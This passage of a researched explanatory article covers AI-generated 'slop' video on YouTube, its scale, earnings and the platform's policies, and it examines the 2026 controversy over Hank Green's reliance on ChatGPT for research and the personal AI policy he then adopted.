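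*Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates total production at between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos in 2026, based on figures from eight services. The researchers also recorded Sora's public feed for 54 days before it closed and counted 3.3 million videos, equivalent to 22 million a year. That is well under 1% of the total, so closing the feed barely reduced the supply. However, many generated videos never reach a public feed, and the estimate doesn't measure how many people watch the rest.

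Estimates of what slop earns are less reliable. Kapwing put the annual income of Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey, at $4.25 million, or about $2 per thousand views on the channel's 2.07 billion views. YouTube generally pays far less for Shorts, and Kapwing didn't know whether the channel was earning advertising money at all. The news site The Decoder gives $33.6 million a year for the ten highest-earning slop channels together. SlashGear's *Study Shows Nearly A Quarter Of YouTube Videos Fed To New Accounts* gives $117 million for all the slop channels Kapwing found among the top 100 in each country. Both totals rest on the same kind of estimate. YouTube said in 2025 that it had paid creators, artists and media companies over $100 billion in four years, so even $117 million would be about half of one percent of a typical year's payments.

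Small sums can still attract many producers. The Decoder cites the journalist Max Read, who says most slop makers live in middle-income countries, such as India, Kenya and Vietnam, where YouTube might pay more than the typical wage. These producers have good reason to continue even if viewers in richer countries lose interest.

So far the evidence supports Green's premise, that everyone will make this material, more than his prediction that people will reject it. In August 2026, Stan reported in *AI "news" channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* that channels inventing stories about the collapse of Democratic-run states were drawing huge numbers of views. Green has noticed something similar with writing. He told Sharma that he finds posts that sound like a chatbot embarrassing, then sees that one has 50,000 likes. "So what do I know?" he said. None of these counts properly tests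 his prediction. That would require following the same viewers for years to see whether they watch less slop as they get used to it.

### What has YouTube done about it?

YouTube has mostly tried to stop paying for slop. In July 2025 it renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and specified that this included mass-produced videos. YouTube called the change minor, because such videos had never qualified for advertising money. In January 2026 it terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026).

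In April an open letter, covered by Fortune (2026), called on YouTube to act on AI slop aimed at children. In July YouTube set out three kinds of video that cannot earn advertising money: generic or repetitive videos, "unsatisfying or off-putting" ones, and AI personas on sensitive topics. Tubefilter (2026) stresses that YouTube was clarifying its existing rules. The second category includes staged animal rescues, whether or not AI made them. According to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content*, YouTube does not consider AI itself the problem. This is close to Green's view that slop is a matter of effort.

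It is hard to tell from a video how much effort went into it, though. Constantin reports that YouTube's software now favours hosts who appear on camera, which hurts people who make careful videos without showing their faces. YouTube has also been testing a survey in which viewers rate slop on a five-point scale, and some people fear that Google will use the answers to train its own video models. Green's forecast has the same problem. If viewers reward signs of human work, such as a face, they will overlook some real work and reward anyone who can fake the signs.

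Losing advertising money doesn't stop every slop channel either. One South Korean channel in Kapwing's report, with 2.02 billion views, appears to earn commission from a link to an online shop. Creators also don't trust YouTube to keep discouraging slop. In August 2026, many feared that a new way of counting views would bring a deluge of it, according to *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* (Mendez, 2026). If slop does decline, it may be because YouTube stopped paying for it, so Green's theory about audiences could still be wrong.

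### What other creators fear and want

Jimmy Donaldson, known as MrBeast, runs the most-subscribed channel on YouTube and is more worried than Green about creators' livelihoods. In October 2025 he wondered what would happen to the millions of people who make videos for a living once AI videos were as good as normal ones, and called these "scary times." In June his analytics company, ViewStats, had tried selling creators an AI tool that generated thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise a video. Other creators objected that it copied their work, and within days he withdrew it and offered links to human thumbnail artists instead.

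Green shares the worry about creators' livelihoods but thinks their problems began with platforms that could replace them at will. He also doubts that AI videos would replace human ones just by matching their quality, because he thinks people care about the human work behind a video. When MrBeast spends a week buried in a coffin, much of the appeal is that he really did it, which an identical AI video would lack. But this protects him only as long as viewers can tell the difference and care about it.

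The German animation studio Kurzgesagt is more concerned about false facts. In its 2025 video *AI Slop Is Destroying The Internet*, it described using AI to research brown dwarfs, objects between planets and stars in size, and finding invented claims among the accurate ones. It then found another channel's video that repeated some of the same falsehoods. A chatbot can later cite such a video as a source, and the error starts to look established. Kurzgesagt's response is to keep having people do its research and writing, and to ask viewers for direct support.

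Green would agree with nearly all of that, since he also wants accurate work to have backing beyond advertising. But he expects trustworthy makers to gain as slop spreads, and Kurzgesagt's example shows a problem his forecast overlooks. Those makers must spend more time checking polluted sources, while careless channels can skip that work.

Some creators welcome AI video. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Sargodha, Pakistan, works full-time making animated AI videos of animals and sing-along songs for children. When the Times asked whether the effects distracted children, she answered that television and other children's YouTube channels also rely heavily on visual effects, and that she was following a model that had existed for years. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, defends AI video more broadly. In remarks to Wired quoted by Kapwing, he said that the share of AI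 in a video doesn't make it better or worse: "What's important is that it was done by a human being."

Green agrees that using AI doesn't automatically make something slop. When Patel mentioned AI videos of Moses as a vlogger crossing the Red Sea, Green granted that someone had come up with a clever idea. But he would want more from Hassan and Mohan than a human somewhere in the process, because a human also types the prompt for the laziest slop. He cares how much thought the person put in. Hassan is right that children's television was full of flashing colours long before AI, but that doesn't make it a good model. Child development experts told the Times that children learn best from a clear story with characters they can become attached to.

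Small children are the hardest audience to fit into Green's forecast. He told The Verge that people watch whatever crosses their feed at 20 and start seeking out sources they trust at 30. Two-year-olds are too young to do that, so any rebellion has to come from their parents. Allison Sims, a mother interviewed by the Times, deleted YouTube from the family's iPad after finding disturbing Shorts in her daughter's viewing history. That also removed her daughter's access to the human performers she watched there, including Ms Rachel and The Wiggles.

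## How did Green use AI himself, and what did the 2026 dispute change?

Green judges AI-assisted work by how much thought a person put into it. In the summer of 2026, an odd phrase in one of his videos led him to admit that he relied too heavily on ChatGPT for research, and viewers then began to ask how much thought he put into his own videos.

### What he had already said

He had not kept his use of AI secret. Complexly has had an AI policy since 2023, according to Trusting News' *Creator's AI controversy is a reminder to talk openly*. In Digiday's undated *Why YouTube and TikTok creators aren’t going all-in on AI-generated videos*, which was online by late 2025, Green said that any words ChatGPT wrote in a script would be "a failure of the policy". By May 2026 he had told Sharma that he often found AI a "useful first step in research". When he knew little about a subject, a chatbot could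 quickly point him to the right papers. Before he used chatbots, he had followed citations from one paper to the next, which was slow and unreliable.

Green said you can't tell what a chatbot has missed, and that in his own areas of expertise its knowledge ran out at about the point where his did. He tried having AI write first drafts but disliked it, because "all my ideas come out in the draft". He was happier with software that cuts pauses and bad takes out of a recording, since that isn't the creative part.

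He had even made a video about one of his AI projects, an app for browsing tens of thousands of photos from the Artemis space mission by when the crew took them. Future Tools' *What Do I Lose If I Give This to AI?*, an essay by a YouTuber who covers AI, recalls that Green said on camera he had built the app with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and that there was "basically zero backlash".

### Two incidents in eight days

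On 22 July 2026 Green posted "You Have Never Seen a Normal Star" on his personal channel. It included a graphic showing how a sphere's volume grows with its radius. The graphic looked AI-generated, and its maths was wrong. Green apologised, said he had been in a rush and had found the image online, and cut that part of the video.

The second incident came in an episode of "Ask Hank Anything" on Complexly's channel, with a fellow creator, SoupyTime. Plagiarism Today dates the episode to 29 July and Eastern Eye to 30 July. In a cutaway to "future Hank", presumably recorded after the main conversation, Green explained what a word is. "A better way to say it, and I appreciate the pushback," he said, is that a word is a human invention that bodies and brains make together.

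Chatbots often thank users for "pushback" when corrected, so many viewers thought Green had read a chatbot's reply aloud by mistake. This was plausible, since a Canadian lawmaker had reportedly done something similar days earlier. Green replied on X that the line was an ad-lib meant for SoupyTime. He acknowledged that the video had an "AI feel" and said he had been "relying too much on generated notes" while overcommitted. The explanation was poorly received, and he deleted the post.

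By 1 August he had written a long apology on Reddit, where the brothers' fans have a forum. He wrote that AI had quickly given him papers he didn't know existed, but he thought it had harmed his work by taking away the freedom to find his own way around a topic. He also said he got an unhealthy level of "dopamine" from using the tools and from "doing more and more".

Green said he would slow down, and he paused two daily puzzle games, SMUSH and 4×3. Accounts differ on his personal channel. *‘I’m mortified’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he planned to pause it, while *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use* (Pearl, 2026) reports less frequent updates. It is unclear whether the channel has gone back to its old schedule or the games have returned. He kept posting on Vlogbrothers, where he presented a personal AI policy on 7 August.

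### What he admits and what he denies

Green admits that he used ChatGPT to find papers and learn about topics, worked from generated notes, and did too much of both. He denies that AI wrote his scripts or the "pushback" line. According to Eastern Eye, he checked his script and research notes and found that the line was unscripted.

Some accounts claim more than the evidence supports. UTS (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, reports as fact that Green read out AI text left in a script. It also says he admitted relying on AI for script writing, which he did not. Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos* is just as definite that the line was not a chatbot's, but that depends on Green's word. The sentence does resemble a chatbot correcting itself, partly because of the phrase "a better way to say it", but someone conceding a point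 to a guest might say much the same, so the wording alone can't show whether a chatbot wrote it.

The journalist Alex Shultz thought Green's explanation was probably worse than the accusation, because if it was true, Green had started to talk like a chatbot (quoted in Lindsay, 2026, *Hank Green’s problem is not with AI*). That seems too harsh, since lying to an audience is surely worse than picking up a phrase. But Green could well have started to talk like a chatbot. Daphne Ippolito, who studies language software at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American that people who rely on AI for writing begin to communicate like it, even when what they say is authentically theirs.

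Borrowed phrases matter less than borrowed ideas. The Future Tools essay describes a hypothetical presenter who reads an idea in a ChatGPT answer, forgets where it came from and repeats it a week later as his own. The essay acknowledges that people absorb ideas from books and friends in the same way, but those ideas come from many sources that disagree with one another, while a chatbot gives a single answer that is already framed. Green came close to conceding this when he wrote, "You need to know that my words are mine." He believed they had been, but he had worked so fast that "my own process isn't actually clear to me".

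### The new rules

UTS printed the text of Green's policy. It refers to LLMs, or large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. In substance it has five rules:

1. No LLM will write, edit or outline any part of a script.
2. The thesis of a video will always come from a human.
3. Videos will contain no AI-generated images or music. If something gets in by accident, he will make his best efforts to remove it.
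4. He will never trust an LLM's output as a source.
5. Educational videos will link to primary sources in their descriptions.

The third rule covers the star graphic, though it requires little more than he had already done. The first goes well beyond what he told Digiday. The old rule was about using ChatGPT's words, and if his account is true, he never broke it. But AI had influenced the work earlier in the process, while he was deciding what a topic was about. He had objected to AI first drafts because he gets his ideas while drafting, and he seems to have learned that he gets some of them while researching too. That is why he added the ban on outlines and the rule about the thesis.

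The policy still lets Green ask ChatGPT to find papers, and perhaps to make notes on them, provided he checks the originals and the notes don't become an outline. It also doesn't prohibit him from writing software with Claude. Viewers can check only the policy's last rule for themselves and must take his word for most of the others.

Complexly's AI policy also lists what AI will not do but doesn't explain what it does. Trusting News, which advises journalists on earning trust, argues that a written policy isn't enough, and uses Complexly's as an example because Green linked to it only after the dispute started. In Trusting News's research, 94% of people wanted journalists to disclose AI use. It recommends saying in everyday coverage which tools you used, what they helped with and how you checked the results. By that standard, a line under each video saying "I used ChatGPT to find some of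 these papers" would be more useful than the policy's five rules.

### Why were people so angry?

Many fans were supportive, but others were not. One called the affair "disgusting" and said it would set science communication back years. Another commenter, whom Pearl quotes, thought that even if AI had valid uses, the community the brothers had built over 20 years would never accept it.

Plagiarism Today says the dispute arose because Green broke his audience's expectations. It argues that viewers come to him to hear from a person, that AI gets in the way, and that they forgive human mistakes more readily than AI ones. After his apology, some people asked whether AI had also written the video behind the 2025 knitting controversy, which Green denied. Donaldson (2026), in *If Even Hank Green Uses AI, What Hope Is There*, expects viewers to re-examine two years of his videos and suspect ChatGPT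 behind every mistake. She thinks trust is nearly impossible to regain after such an admission. She goes too far in suggesting that his words were not his own, but he can't easily disprove the suspicion.

People reacted calmly to the Artemis app, even though Green had used AI just as openly there, and more extensively. This supports Plagiarism Today's argument, because people don't watch him for his code.

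Lindsay thinks the real problem was burnout. She points out that headlines about "AI addiction" attributed to Green a word he hadn't used, and that his full sentence about dopamine is as much about doing more and more as about chatbots. Green also gave rushing as his excuse for the star graphic. Fans run a counter of the days since he last started something new, which stood at 13 when YouTube published an interview with him that July. In the same interview he said of Vlogbrothers, "We can mess up," and asked why he should care if people thought less of it. Within days he wrote that his greatest fear was "ruining myself for people".

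Lindsay is right about the pressure, but overwork and AI are hard to separate. AI let Green make more, so he took on more, and then he needed AI to keep up. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* quotes the journalist Matthew Zeitlin, who observed that Green was "actually experiencing AI-assisted productivity increases", which is what AI companies promise. Green addressed both causes by cutting his output and writing rules for AI. Plagiarism Today sympathises with him over his workload, but its writer, who has studied plagiarism for decades, hears the same excuse from plagiarists.

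Axios itself sees a purity test, in which people treat asking a chatbot for guidance the same as having it generate the whole work. Neither admitting AI use nor denying it protects people from criticism. Green's denial persuaded few of his critics, and his admission brought more anger. In the same period a novelist lost a $2 million book deal amid rumours of AI use, which he denied.

This has some merit, but Green's case is a poor example of disclosure failing. He had told Sharma in an interview months earlier that he used AI for research, and nobody seems to have minded. Perhaps few of his fans heard the interview. They did hear his later admission, which looked like a confession because they thought they had already caught him.

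### Where other science communicators draw the line

Joe Hanson, who hosts Be Smart on PBS, told Scientific American that he has also used AI to "wade through the complexity" of his topics. He doesn't think one rule can suit every communicator. Because trust "is our currency" in science communication, he said, he advises communicators to tell their audience honestly how they use AI and use the reaction to decide whether to continue.

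Hanson's method would have spared Green the surprise. But an audience is better at judging whether a practice feels honest than whether it makes a video less accurate, so viewers could accept a research method that introduces errors or reject a careful one because it involves a chatbot.

Raven Baxter, a molecular biologist known as Raven the Science Maven, uses AI for coding and for finding out what interests her audience. When a topic is outside her expertise, she prefers to ask other scientists. Green, by contrast, found AI most helpful on subjects he barely knew, because finding the right papers takes longest there. But he was also least likely to notice a missing paper or a misleading summary on those subjects. Baxter's approach is safer, at least for people who can get scientists to answer their questions.

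Few people can do that every week. Kanta Dihal, who teaches science communication at Imperial College London, told Scientific American that keeping up with research at a human pace is "almost impossible" and that a system to do the filtering would be welcome. Green ran into difficulty because his AI-generated notes did more than filter research.

### Why YouTube required no label

YouTube's rules did not require Green to disclose any of this. Under YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* (2024), creators must tell viewers when they use generative AI or other altered media to make content that people could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene or event. YouTube exempts clearly unrealistic or animated material, special effects, and generative AI used for "production assistance", which includes help with research and scripts.

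The rule protects people from mistaking invented footage for real footage. A video of Green talking to a camera would still be real footage even if ChatGPT had written every word. The star graphic probably needed no label either, because nobody would mistake a diagram of spheres for a filmed event.

YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* describes stricter enforcement from May 2026. If a creator doesn't say whether a video uses AI and YouTube's software detects significant photorealistic AI, YouTube adds a label itself. It now puts the label for such material directly below long videos and on top of Shorts. Creators can correct a label they think is wrong, except in a few cases, such as videos made with YouTube's own AI tools or carrying C2PA metadata that marks them as fully AI-generated. A label alone does not affect recommendations or earnings. These measures don't cover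 the use of AI for research, which leaves no trace in the picture for software to detect.

So the standards for research come from creators and their audiences. The cook and YouTuber Adam Ragusea said the affair was a chance to examine how fact-based channels set and enforce editorial standards. In an earlier example from UTS, Johnny Harris, a former Vox journalist, began linking to his sources after other YouTubers published videos checking his facts. Green's fifth rule is to do the same. He also wants every creator to put an AI policy in their video descriptions, according to Future Tools. On WNYC's *Your Personal AI Policy*, Marina Bolotnikova of Vox concluded that everybody needs one. Cobb (2026) reported in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* that by 25 August many creators and the businesses that work with them were reconsidering their own use of AI.

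### Did he contradict himself?

Green's case against Sora mostly holds up. He had criticized a feed of synthetic video and how easily it let people make fakes, and searching for papers with a chatbot involves neither. The star graphic is closer to his complaint, because he showed an AI-made falsehood to people who trust him. He did so by accident, much as his peers fell for the pet bear, which if anything supports his point that such things easily get past careful people.

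Green's argument about friction is more awkward for him. He had shouted at Sam Altman that friction matters, but he used Altman's product to avoid the friction of following citations by hand. The cases differ because making fakes harder to produce protects other people, whereas doing research the slow way mainly protected the quality of his own thinking. Still, he conceded in his apology that the slow method had been doing him some good.

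Some critics called him a hypocrite for using models trained on other people's work and run in power-hungry data centres. Green replied on Reddit that he was "not a pure AI-hater", that the way companies trained these models "deeply disturbs" him, and that worrying about the climate did not mean wanting the technology gone. His position is consistent, like that of someone who drives to work and campaigns for cleaner cars. But it is less persuasive because he did not need ChatGPT, having made videos for some 15 years before it existed.

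Green's use of AI is least consistent with his main fear, that a few companies will control what everyone knows. When he asks ChatGPT which papers to read, its selection influences what he tells an audience of millions, including people who avoid chatbots. Reading the papers himself reduces the risk, but he can't read the ones ChatGPT failed to find, and people who follow the links to his sources won't find them there either.

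The damage to his promise of authenticity is clearer. He had argued that viewers will pay for a process they can trust, then had to admit that he had lost track of his own. But the backlash fits his prediction that people learn to recognise AI-sounding work and rebel against it. His fans noticed a four-word phrase and were furious, although they are not typical viewers.
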